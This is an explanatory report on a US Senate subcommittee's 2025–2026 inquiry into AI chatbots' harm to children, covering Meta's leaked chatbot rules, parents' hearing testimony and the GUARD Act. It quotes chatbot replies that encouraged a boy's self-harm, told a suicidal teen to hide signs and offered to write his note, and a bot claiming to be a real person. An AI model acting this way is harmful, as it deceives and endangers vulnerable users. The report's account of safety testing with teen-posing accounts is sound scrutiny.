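# Josh Hawley's Senate crime subcommittee and the harm AI chatbots do to children, 2025–2026

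## The investigation of Meta's chatbot rules, from August 2025

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has chaired the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism since 2025. In August 2025 he opened an investigation into Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, over the rules its staff had written for AI chatbots. These programs answer open-ended input with text, speech or images that nobody has fully written in advance. Reuters had just reported that Meta's rules let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. A month later three parents testified before the subcommittee, and Hawley widened the inquiry to five companies. He and other members later wrote bills that would let families sue AI companies for harm and would keep minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a lasting personal or emotional relationship with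 the user.

### The subcommittee and its powers

Republicans hold six of the subcommittee's eleven seats and Democrats five, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress*. The ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, is Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat who holds the same post on the full committee. The subcommittee oversees the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, according to *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Announces Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments* (2025), from Britt's office, so chatbots are not an obvious part of its work. Hawley brought them into that work by treating the matter as one of possible crimes against children.

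The subcommittee can hold hearings and take sworn testimony with only one senator present. Its chair can also send a company a document request, a letter asking for records, but the company is not legally required to comply. A subpoena would be binding, but Hawley cannot issue one alone. Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure*, only the chair of the full committee, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, can issue a subpoena, and he needs either Durbin's agreement or a committee vote. The subcommittee cannot pass a bill, but it can send one to the full committee, which can report it to the Senate only if a majority of the committee is present and most of those present vote in favor.

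### What Reuters found in Meta's rules

On August 14, 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz published two articles that drew on an internal Meta document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces both articles, which were part of the work that won Horwitz and a colleague the 2026 prize for beat reporting. Meta's employees and contractors used the document, which ran to more than 200 pages, to decide which answers to accept when they built and trained the company's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist.

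The staff who wrote the standards cautioned that "acceptable" answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. Horwitz told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that nobody would try to correct a model's answer if it was acceptable. The standards therefore set a minimum. They do not show that Meta told its chatbots to seek children out, and Senator Josh Hawley's office overstated the case in the press release announcing the investigation, *'Kids Deserve Protection'* (2025), whose headline accused Meta of training chatbots "to Target Children". But Horwitz also called the standards an operational document that Meta was using to train its models, which makes it hard to dismiss them as just a draft.

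Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child as attractive. One approved sample answer praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old as a work of art. Sample dialogue for romantic role play with a minor included physical intimacy. But the rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable and, in a passage that *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quoted, describing sexual actions to a child during role play.

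Facebook and Instagram accounts have a minimum age of 13 (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Meta defends its child safety efforts*), so the eight-year-old in the example should not have been on either platform. Someone at Meta had evidently considered that younger children might use them anyway.

The standards also permitted content unrelated to children. They barred hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, so a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could write a false story about a living member of the British royal family if it added a disclaimer. It could tell someone that doctors usually treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because Meta did not require information to be accurate. Meta did forbid chatbots from giving definitive legal, medical or financial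 advice and from encouraging people to break the law. Horwitz found no restriction on a chatbot telling users that it was a real person or proposing to meet them.

His second article addressed that last gap. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had been failing since a stroke, exchanged romantic messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". It told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to catch a train there in March 2025 and died three days later. Wongbandue was an adult, and the article could not establish how much the chatbot and his condition each contributed to his death, but the chat transcript, unlike the standards, is direct evidence of how a Meta product behaved in public use.

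Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, confirmed that the document was genuine. He told Reuters that the examples concerning children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. He also acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on sexualized role play with minors inconsistently. His explanation is weak, because Meta removed the passages only after Horwitz asked about them in August, and it implies that lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist all missed the error. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it kept the provisions allowing romantic role play with adults. It also declined to provide the revised document, so outsiders could not check what its rules now permitted.

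At the end of August 2025 Meta began training its chatbots to avoid talking with teenagers about romance or self-harm. It also limited teenagers to characters built for education and creativity, which cut off personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). Stephanie Otway, another Meta spokesperson, called these "interim changes". In October Meta announced controls to let parents switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, but would leave its general assistant, Meta AI, open to them.

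### The letter of August 15

The day after the Reuters articles appeared, Hawley (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to announce an investigation into whether Meta's generative AI products "enable exploitation, deception, or other criminal ..." and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. Showing criminal harm requires some account of what happened to actual children, while showing deception requires a public statement and proof that people at Meta knew it was false when they made it. A policy document can support either case but is not enough to prove it.

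Hawley asked for five groups of records, including every draft, marked-up revision and final version of the standards, with regional variants and the policies that came before and after. These would show when the passages on children were added and could be used to test Stone's account. A passage that had survived several rounds of editing would be much harder to explain as a mistake than one added shortly before Reuters saw the document. Comments in the drafts might also show whether anyone had objected.

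The next group of requests covered scope and enforcement. Hawley asked for a list of the products the standards governed, the specifications of the filters meant to catch bad answers, the guidelines for the people who rated those answers, and the known gaps. He also asked how Meta blocked romantic exchanges with users under 18 and what it did when it did not know a user's age. These records would show how the written rules were applied to the chatbots that children could use. They might also help Meta, because if filters had blocked what the standards allowed, the harm would be smaller than the document suggests.

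The third group of documents Hawley asked for consisted of safety reviews, incident logs and post-mortems, which were the most likely to contain evidence of actual harm, if Meta had collected any. Two of the subjects he listed, in-person meetings and medical advice, came from the Reuters articles. He also asked for anything staff had prepared for senior leaders about these risks. Horwitz had reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Zuckerberg scolded product managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Briefing papers could show whether he had seen specific warnings about children before he said this.

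To establish whether Meta had deceived anyone, Hawley requested drafts, talking points and statements about the safety of minors and the limits of medical advice, intended for users, advertisers, app stores, Congress or the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency). Comparing these with the incident logs would show what Meta was telling people when it learned of a problem.

In the final and narrowest group, Hawley asked only for documents "sufficient to establish" who had decided to remove or revise parts of the standards, when and why, and what had then changed in the products. These would show whether anyone at Meta had tried to fix the rules before a reporter asked about them, and whether deleting the text had any effect on models already trained under it. Horwitz's reporting gave some reason to doubt that it had. Four months after Wongbandue's death, the chatbots were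 still flirting with a Reuters reporter and suggesting dates, though the reporter was an adult and Meta had not changed its rules for adults.

Meta had until September 19 to produce the records. Hawley told the company to preserve them immediately, including text messages and personal devices that employees used for work. He had no subpoena of his own, so the preservation demand may have been the most useful part of the letter. Preserved records could still be obtained through a later subpoena or a lawsuit.

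On August 19, ten senators, including Hawley and three other members of his subcommittee, sent Zuckerberg eleven questions (U.S. Senate, 2025). They asked for the updated policies and the names of the people or teams who had approved the originals. On September 8, Markey (2025), a Massachusetts Democrat who does not sit on the subcommittee, requested a copy of the standards and urged Meta, as he had in 2023, to bar minors from its chatbots. He wrote that he had also asked in 2023 whether the company had studied the emotional effects of chatbots on young users, and that Meta had ignored the question.

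### Five companies and a wider request

On September 18, before the first deadline and two days after the parents testified at a hearing that Zuckerberg had declined to attend, Hawley sent document requests to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. His office announced the requests in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). The answers were due on October 17. Character.AI ran a service built around AI characters, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Snap owns the messaging app Snapchat.

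The annex that Hawley (2025) attached to his letter to Meta has thirteen numbered questions and a closing demand for all related documents. His August request had concerned the history of one document, but this one covered a whole line of business. He asked each company to identify its safety tests on children and teenagers, any research it had suppressed, delayed or discontinued, and every outside warning it had received. These questions concern what each company knew, since a company that had stopped its own study or shelved a researcher's findings could not easily say later that the harm was unforeseeable.

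In several questions about design, Hawley asked the companies to list the features meant to increase the time people spend with a chatbot, explain how they had weighed those features against children's safety, and describe how their products simulate relationships or foster dependency. He also asked for average hours of use, with separate figures for users under 18 and for the hours between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. These figures would help senators and researchers see where to look for harm, although heavy use at night by minors would not prove that a chatbot had caused any.

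Some of the questions are loosely drafted. One is a request for "all instances" in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to block, content about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or sexual interaction with young users. No company could answer that in full, because it can count only the failures it has noticed. Another is about how often "a user in the State" registered with a birth date under 13 and changed it to an older one within an hour, but the annex doesn't identify the state. The second question is still a good one, because such a quick change strongly suggests that a child has just learned which birth date to enter. A company that logs these changes therefore has reason to suspect it is serving children under 13.

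The letter's main statistic is unreliable. Hawley wrote that more than seventy percent of American children "are now using AI chatbots". He gave no source, but the figure matches a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, which the ten senators had cited in August. Markey accurately reported its finding that 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions at least once. Hawley's wording changed teenagers to children, companions to chatbots in general, and past use to current use. Regular use was clearly lower, though the senators' letters disagree about how much. The ten senators put it at over half of all teenagers. Markey applied 52 percent to those who had tried a companion, which would come to about 37 percent of all teenagers. Either share is large enough to justify an inquiry.

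### What came of the requests

As of December 2026, neither Hawley nor any of the five companies had published a reply or any documents produced in response. There is also no public sign of a subpoena, a subcommittee report or a formal finding on either of the questions Hawley set out in August 2025. The companies may have complied in private, since Hawley had offered to discuss confidentiality agreements for proprietary material, but they may equally have sent little or nothing.

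Hawley said in his first letter that he wanted to learn who approved the rules, how long they were in effect and what Meta had done to stop the conduct. The public still knows who approved them mainly from Reuters, which reported a list of departments and one job title. Most of what is known about Meta's response comes from the company's own announcements. The subcommittee has published nothing about how long the rules were in effect.

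New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in state court over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. Unlike Hawley, he could use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must give the other its relevant records. In January 2026 internal Meta emails and messages from the case became public. Reuters reported that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions even though safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. The state alleged that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, had rejected its staff's recommendations for guardrails. Meta answered that the attorney general was cherry-picking documents to paint a misleading picture, and plaintiffs do select documents to help win their case. But Meta's employees wrote these messages to one another at the time, and the messages are evidence of what senior leaders knew,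 which was the point of Hawley's request for leadership briefings. They also cast doubt on the claim that permissive rules for minors were merely a drafting error, although approving a product for teenagers is different from approving the sentences that Reuters found.

In another letter, sent in October 2026, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat on the subcommittee, pressed Google about the risks of AI in schools and asked it to explain its research, as Keith (2026) reported in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*.

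## The hearing of September 16, 2025

Seven senators attended the hearing, which lasted about an hour and 40 minutes. The Republicans were Hawley, Katie Britt of Alabama and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The Democrats were Durbin, Blumenthal, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Peter Welch of Vermont, who sits on the full committee but not the subcommittee. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), records sworn testimony from five witnesses, three of them parents. The others were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association (APA), the largest professional body for US psychologists.

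Hawley had invited the companies and asked Zuckerberg to come or send someone, but nobody came. Blackburn read out her office telephone number for Zuckerberg and said the senators might subpoena him if he was "too chicken" to call. All three parents were suing the companies they testified about and both experts wanted regulation, so nobody in the room had a reason to challenge the testimony. The companies are to blame for that, but their side has to come from court filings and press statements.

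### The three families

Two of the three children had died. The third, the son of a Texas woman who testified as Jane Doe, was in residential treatment. Doe had never spoken publicly before. She said her son, a teenager with autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's App Store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. Within months he was having daily panic attacks, had lost 20 pounds and had begun to harm himself. His parents had limited his screen time, set parental controls and kept him off social media.

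Doe found the conversations when she took her son's phone, and Hawley displayed several of them. In one, a Character.AI character wrote that self-harm felt good for a moment and that it was telling him this because it loved him. When he considered showing his parents the injuries, the reply discouraged him. Another character blamed his parents for the self-harm. Doe said her son had never hurt himself before, and that the first injuries she noticed dated from the same time as the messages. When the family consulted a psychologist, the psychologist answered that a chatbot wasn't real.

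Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Florida, spoke about her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. In 2023 he quit basketball, his grades dropped and his parents found him a tutor and a therapist, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Garcia discovered his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character only after he died. She testified that Character.AI's chatbots had engaged him in sexual role play and posed as a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the chatbot never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to a person. On his last night he asked what would happen if he came home to it right then, and it urged him to. Garcia has not been allowed to read his final messages because Character.AI claims them as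 trade secrets.

Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework, and his parents thought of it as a study tool. Raine's written statement in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) described how ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant over several months. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions where his family would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT told him not to leave it. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT replied that he did not owe them his survival. It also offered to write his suicide note.

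### Chat logs and the question of cause

The logs are the strongest evidence the parents brought, because they record what the products wrote to children. But they don't show how much of each boy's decline came from the chatbot. A teenager may turn to a chatbot because he is already in distress, so the hours he spends with it would be partly a symptom. Doe's account comes closest to ruling this out, because the self-harm was new and began alongside messages that described it approvingly, but it depends on her memory of the timing.

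OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Its answer to the family's lawsuit cites problems Adam had before he used ChatGPT and more than 100 occasions on which it directed him to crisis lines or people he trusted, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. This is compatible with much of what Adam's father said, since his written statement acknowledged that ChatGPT had displayed hotline information but complained that it kept helping anyway.

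Raine also testified that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. The count is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because a message that gives a suicide hotline number also mentions suicide. ChatGPT's individual replies are much harder to defend. Telling a suicidal boy to hide the signs from his family was dangerous, whatever his condition had been beforehand.

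One of Doe's claims went further than the text she had. She testified that the chatbot told her son that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024) quotes the message, in which the bot wrote that it was sometimes not surprised by news of children killing their parents after a decade of abuse, and added, "I just have no hope for your parents". It was appalling for a product to send this to an angry teenager, but the message expresses sympathy with such killings and does not tell him to commit one.

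The senators stretched the evidence more than the parents did. Doe said that Character.AI had forced the family into arbitration under a contract that capped its liability at $100. Her written statement, *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025), which uses her court initials, describes the sum the same way. Hawley asked whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks", and she said that was correct. Durbin and Blackburn then repeated the claim, and articles such as Futurism's *Safety Last* carried Hawley's version. A cap in a standard contract is the most a company says it could owe any user, whereas an offer would have been Character.AI's own valuation of what happened to this boy. Doe's lawyers described the arbitration at length in later written answers (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025) and did not mention an offer. They reported that the arbitrator had found the arbitration clause unenforceable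 against her son.

Hawley also read out Meta's leaked rules on romantic conversations with children and asked Garcia and Doe whether this had happened to their sons. "I realize this a different company, but it's the same policy," he said, and Garcia agreed. Both boys had used Character.AI, and nobody at the hearing produced an internal document from that company. The chats show that its product behaved in ways Meta's rules would have allowed, but not that anyone at Character.AI had approved this behavior, and Garcia had no way of knowing whether anyone had.

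Hawley's broadest claim was that the companies groom children on purpose to keep them using the product. Torney agreed when Hawley asked him about it. Garcia cited public remarks by Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, about wanting to launch as fast as he could, though these are evidence only of haste. Prinstein gave an explanation that doesn't require a plan to harm anyone. He said that chatbots learn from the whole internet, including forums that encourage self-harm and teach children to hide it, and that their makers build them to agree with users and keep them talking.

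The evidence better supports a charge of neglect. Raine pointed out that ChatGPT shuts down conversations on some political topics, so OpenAI could have made it do the same for suicide. In written answers, Doe made a similar point about the tools chatbot companies use to block copyright violations. Doe also described a Character.AI filter that hid a harmful reply behind a warning but let the child keep pressing return until another harmful reply got through. If that is accurate, the company had recognized the danger and settled for a weak remedy.

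### The Common Sense Media poll and tests

Torney said that three in four teenagers had used AI companions and that only 37 percent of parents knew their children were using AI. Durbin and Britt repeated both figures, which come from different surveys. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) takes the first from a nationally representative poll about companions, which was also the source of the senators' 72 percent figure in August. It takes the second from a 2024 report about generative AI of any kind. Together the figures suggest that many parents don't know what their children use, but they cannot show how many parents of companion users are unaware of it.

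Torney's definition of a companion is also broad. It includes ChatGPT when someone uses it for emotional support, so the 72 percent covers more than teenagers on apps like Character.AI. The poll defined regular use as at least a few times a month. About one in three teenage users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, according to *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Keesing and Sunderland, 2025).

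The tests are more useful than the poll for judging the products. Common Sense Media worked on them with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab, which studies mental health and technology. Testers used accounts that posed as teenagers, some of them 14, and raised subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sex. Torney reported that Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations with clear suicidal or self-harm content, but he did not tell the senators how many conversations the figure was based on. In one exchange he reproduced, a tester said they intended to die immediately, and Meta AI urged them to talk to someone but gave no hotline. The result therefore depends partly on what the testers counted as appropriate.

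Tests like these show what a chatbot can produce but don't measure how often real teenagers receive it. Meta had made that objection to earlier tests by *The Wall Street Journal*, calling the use they described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The objection has some force when a tester steers a long conversation toward trouble, but very little when the tester plainly states that the user is about to die, as a real child in danger might. *The Washington Post* independently confirmed many of the results. Torney also said his researchers had obtained dangerous replies from Meta AI the night before the hearing, more than two weeks after Meta announced it was retraining its chatbots.

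Other companies' products failed too. When testers described symptoms of psychosis, both ChatGPT and the teen version of Google's Gemini encouraged the delusions. The companies have since replaced those models, so the results describe their 2025 products.

Such tests are harder to repeat than they should be. Torney told senators in written answers that October that the work technically violates the terms of service of nearly every major platform (*Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, 2025). OpenAI's policies, for example, prohibited "unsolicited safety testing". He rated OpenAI, Google, Snap and the AI company Anthropic as highly cooperative with his organization's reviews, and Meta and Character.AI as uncooperative. Common Sense Media was not a neutral tester, since it was also campaigning for Meta to remove companions for minors, but the companies could have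 responded by publishing their own failure rates.

### What psychologists know so far

Prinstein summarized five concerns from a health advisory that the APA had recently issued:

- Toys with built-in chatbots could interfere with the bonds that infants and toddlers form with adults.
- Chatbots exploit adolescents' sensitivity to social approval, and they take up time that young people need for learning to get along with others.
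- Companies can use children's private disclosures commercially.
- People use AI to make fake sexual images of real people, most often women and children.
- Chatbots present themselves as licensed psychologists.

The second concern has the most research behind it, though most of that research is not about chatbots. In his written testimony in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein (2025) cited decades of work linking friendships in adolescence to health, income and even lifespan in adulthood. To apply this work to chatbots, he had to assume that they replace time with friends rather than time alone or on other screens. He told Britt that "we need desperately more research" on long-term effects, and he noted in a footnote to his written statement that several of the papers he cited were preprints or preliminary data under review.

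Some of his claims went further than his sources. He told the senators that almost half of young children interact with AI daily, but the figure in his written testimony is for voice assistants, not the talking toys he was warning about. He also said that science shows many young people are more likely to trust AI than their parents or teachers, but the two works he cites for this appear from their titles to be a study of social media and mental health and a set of recommendations for parents and educators of young children.

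The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Prinstein acknowledged that some research on adults finds that companions relieve loneliness in the short term, while studies that followed users over time found that it got worse. Adolescents who use AI for companionship are, on average, lonelier and in worse mental health than those who don't. But these studies surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether chatbots made them lonely or lonely people sought out chatbots. Torney called the companies' claim that companions reduce loneliness "false and dangerous", but the Harvard Business School working paper he cited for that claim reported that companions do reduce loneliness.

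By the summer of 2026, hundreds of people had contacted Meetali Jain, one of Doe's lawyers, blaming chatbots for suicides, delusions or dependency, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026). Because these people chose to contact a lawyer who sues chatbot companies, their number doesn't show how common such harm is, but it does make it hard to treat the three families at the hearing as isolated cases. The Bureau also reported that dependency seemed especially prevalent among boys and men, and that there was little research to explain why.

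Prinstein argued that Congress did not need to wait for long-term studies. That is reasonable for measures with little downside, such as reminding children that they are talking to a machine. The case for keeping all minors away from a type of product depends more on the tests and chat logs than on psychological research.

### What the witnesses asked for

Britt asked each witness to name one thing that Congress or the companies should do. The table combines their replies with the requests in their testimony and later written answers.

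| Witness | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Jane Doe | Safety testing and outside certification before release; liability as for other unsafe consumer goods; a ban on forced arbitration; age checks and parental consent for products that nobody independent has found safe |
| Megan Garcia | Age verification that keeps under-18s off chatbots; testing before release; publication of the companies' own research |
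| Matthew Raine | A guarantee from OpenAI that ChatGPT is safe, or the withdrawal of GPT-4o, the model Adam used; no discussion of suicide or self-harm with minors; parental controls as a bare minimum |
| Torney | Age checks and no AI companions for minors; liability for harm to children; mandatory testing and public reporting of failures; freedom for states to pass their own laws |
| Prinstein | Frequent reminders that a chatbot is not human; a ban on posing as a licensed professional; independent testing before release; a ban on selling minors' data; rules on who is liable; money for long-term research |

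More witnesses supported testing chatbots before release than any other proposal. Only Garcia and Torney explicitly asked for a ban on minors' use, and Garcia's proposal covered chatbots in general. Raine questioned why young people needed AI companionship at all, while Prinstein asked for safer design instead of a ban. No witness said yes when Klobuchar asked whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI.

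### Changes at OpenAI and Character.AI

On the morning of the hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a post on teenagers' safety, freedom and privacy. He wrote that OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT and would treat them as minors when in doubt. The version for minors would not flirt or discuss suicide. If a minor had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and the danger was imminent. Hawley held up the post at the hearing and remarked sarcastically on the coincidence of its timing.

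OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of that month. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours of use and receive an alert if the system detected signs of serious distress. In his later written answers, *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) cited a *Washington Post* columnist who had bypassed the controls in minutes. Even if the controls worked perfectly, they would help only parents who knew they had a reason to use them, and the Raines had not known.

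OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, and it does not depend on the parents. In principle, it largely meets Raine's demand that ChatGPT never discuss suicide with a minor. Its value depends on how often it mistakes a child for an adult, and Torney had complained that companies would not disclose how accurate their age checks were.

Character.AI went further, announcing at the end of October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. Garcia had asked for almost exactly this at the hearing six weeks earlier. The hearing was not the only pressure on the company, which also faced several lawsuits and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission.

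## The GUARD Act, October 2025 to May 2026: a ban on AI companions for minors

Four weeks after the hearing, Hawley was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors, according to Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill* (2025). He introduced it on October 28, 2025 as S. 3062, the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, or GUARD Act. Blumenthal, who had worked with Hawley on AI since 2023, led the Democratic sponsors. The Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text on April 30, 2026, and Grassley reported the new version to the full Senate on May 11. The official print, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), contains both texts.

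The bill bans minors only from AI companions, while its disclosure rules and two new federal crimes apply to AI chatbots in general. The definition of a companion therefore determines which chatbots minors cannot use.

### What counts as an AI companion

The bill defines chatbots broadly but exempts any program that gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. It does not define "contextualized replies".

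To be a companion, a chatbot must first behave in a way that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user". It must also do at least one of these things:

- show lasting affection or attachment toward the user, or engage in exchanges in which the user makes emotional disclosures;
- present a lasting identity or character and pass itself off as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

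The October definition covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The new definition depends on what a chatbot does, so a company can't avoid the ban by arguing that it only meant to build an assistant. But the same product might count as a companion for one teenager and not for another.

The ban clearly covers an app on which a 15-year-old chats for weeks with a fictional boyfriend, because the character is fictional and persistent and the conversation simulates a relationship. It would also easily cover the Character.AI chats that Garcia and Doe described.

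General assistants are a harder case, and they matter because Adam Raine was using ChatGPT. Suppose a 16-year-old who normally asks an assistant for help with homework tells it about a breakup, and a week later it remembers. The boy has made an emotional disclosure, so the assistant meets one of the conditions on the list. Whether it also simulates a relationship or an emotional interaction depends partly on what the word "sustained" modifies. If it modifies only the relationship, one sympathetic conversation may be enough. If it also modifies the emotional interaction, the assistant's memory matters, because asking the boy a week later how he is feeling would bring it much closer to being a companion. Medill News Service reported that the bill distinguishes companions from chatbots like ChatGPT, but its text does not exempt general assistants. A company could probably keep teenagers on a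 version that responds briefly to distress and refers them to a person.

A shop's help bot that can only track orders and arrange returns falls within the exemption. If the shop built the bot on a general model that will also solve algebra problems, it probably loses the exemption and has to carry the disclosures, including one that it does not provide psychological services. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that a bot that tries to empathize with frustrated customers might even count as a companion. That reading is strained, because an apology for a late parcel hardly simulates a relationship, but a cautious company may not want to test it in court.

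### Age checks, the ban and the disclosures

Anyone offering a companion to the public would have to require accounts. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, the company would have to freeze every existing companion account until its user proved they were an adult. New users would have to prove this when signing up, and the company would have to recheck all users periodically, though the bill sets no interval. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* wrongly reported that users would have to produce identification or other sensitive data every time they talked to a companion.

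A company can verify age using government identification, or age information from a bank, an app store or a device's operating system if that provider has checked identification itself. It can also use any other commercially reasonable method that determines with reasonable certainty whether someone is an adult, but asking for a birth date is not enough. It may hire another firm to do the checking, though not one with close ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and it remains liable if that firm fails.

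If an age check finds that a user is a minor, the company must keep that user off all its AI companions, even if a parent consents. This duty depends on the result of the check, so a company that checked properly would apparently not violate the ban if a teenager got through with a borrowed ID. An adult who can't prove their age loses access.

The disclosure rules protect adults as well. Every chatbot offered to consumers must state at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and it must not claim to be human, as "Big sis Billie" did to Thongbue Wongbandue. It must not pose as a licensed professional. At the start and at regular intervals, it must also state that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services, and advise users to consult a professional. A chatbot could still answer a medical question, so the rules do not ban speech about these subjects,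 although NetChoice (2026), an internet industry trade association, called similar rules in the October text a ban.

### Crimes, penalties and enforcement

The first new crime is offering the public a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, erotically describes or simulates it to them, or gives them certain sexual material. The second is offering one that solicits, induces or coerces minors to kill or injure themselves, or to commit homicide or imminent violence. For both crimes, prosecutors must prove that the company knew what its chatbot was doing or recklessly disregarded it. Recklessness in criminal law usually means ignoring a serious risk that one is aware of, so a single reply that nobody could have foreseen would not be enough. Incident logs and staff warnings, which Hawley had requested from the companies in 2025, would be central evidence of what a company knew.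 Each offense carries a fine of up to $250,000 and no prison term.

The second crime may not cover what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine. The October text applied to a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, which describes those replies fairly well. Under the new wording, a defense lawyer could argue that helping someone who already intends to die is not soliciting, inducing or coercing. The message to Doe's son about children who kill their parents would be even harder to prosecute.

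The bill would let the US Attorney General sue over violations of its age-check requirement, ban and disclosure rules, and seek an injunction, restitution and civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. It does not define what counts as one violation. A company that skipped the age checks and let in 10,000 minors could face up to $2.5 billion in penalties if each minor with an account counts as a violation, but at most $250,000 if skipping the checks counts as one violation in total.

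State attorneys general can sue only for injunctions, so any financial penalty depends on the US Attorney General's willingness to pursue it. The bill gives families no right to sue, though Hawley and Durbin sought one in other bills. State laws that are "at least as protective" of chatbot users stay in force. Courts would have to decide whether a state law meets that standard if, for example, it has stronger crisis safeguards but an exception for parental consent.

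### How the bill changed

| | October 28, 2025 | May 11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | All AI chatbots | AI companions only |
| Reminder that a chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Who can commit the crimes | Anyone who designs, develops or offers a chatbot | Anyone who makes one publicly available |
| Sexual content | Chatbot "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct | Chatbot engages minors in such conduct or presents it to them erotically |
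| Self-harm and violence | Encouraging, promoting or coercing; users of any age | Soliciting, inducing or coercing; minors only |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney General's powers | Subpoenas; any regulations necessary | No subpoena power; regulations cannot add requirements that the bill does not expressly authorize |

The first change is the most important. Under the October text, an adult would have had to prove their age before asking any chatbot for a recipe. The old sexual content offense was also very broad, since hardly any company could show that its chatbot posed no risk. Dropping the 30-minute reminder is harder to justify, because the reminder would have put little burden on companies and Prinstein had told the hearing that reminders should be frequent.

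The changes closely match the critics' complaints. A week before the committee vote, NetChoice wrote that a restaurant or airline with a chat feature would end up checking the age of everyone who visited its website. Days later, EFF warned that the bill could cut a student off from homework help and require age checks for search engines that use AI. Hawley's replacement text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), limited the checks to AI companions. EFF attributed the narrowing to criticism but did not say which critics had persuaded Hawley.

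The Raines, Garcia and hundreds of others signed a letter urging the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees not to replace the GUARD Act with something weaker, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). Duball reported in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that Hawley called his bill "very modest" at the markup and said he had sometimes thought it should go much further.

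### The committee vote and the House bill

The committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30 as several of the parents watched. Mollenkamp described the vote in *Ban on kids' companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee* but gave the $100,000 fine and the 30-minute reminder from the October text.

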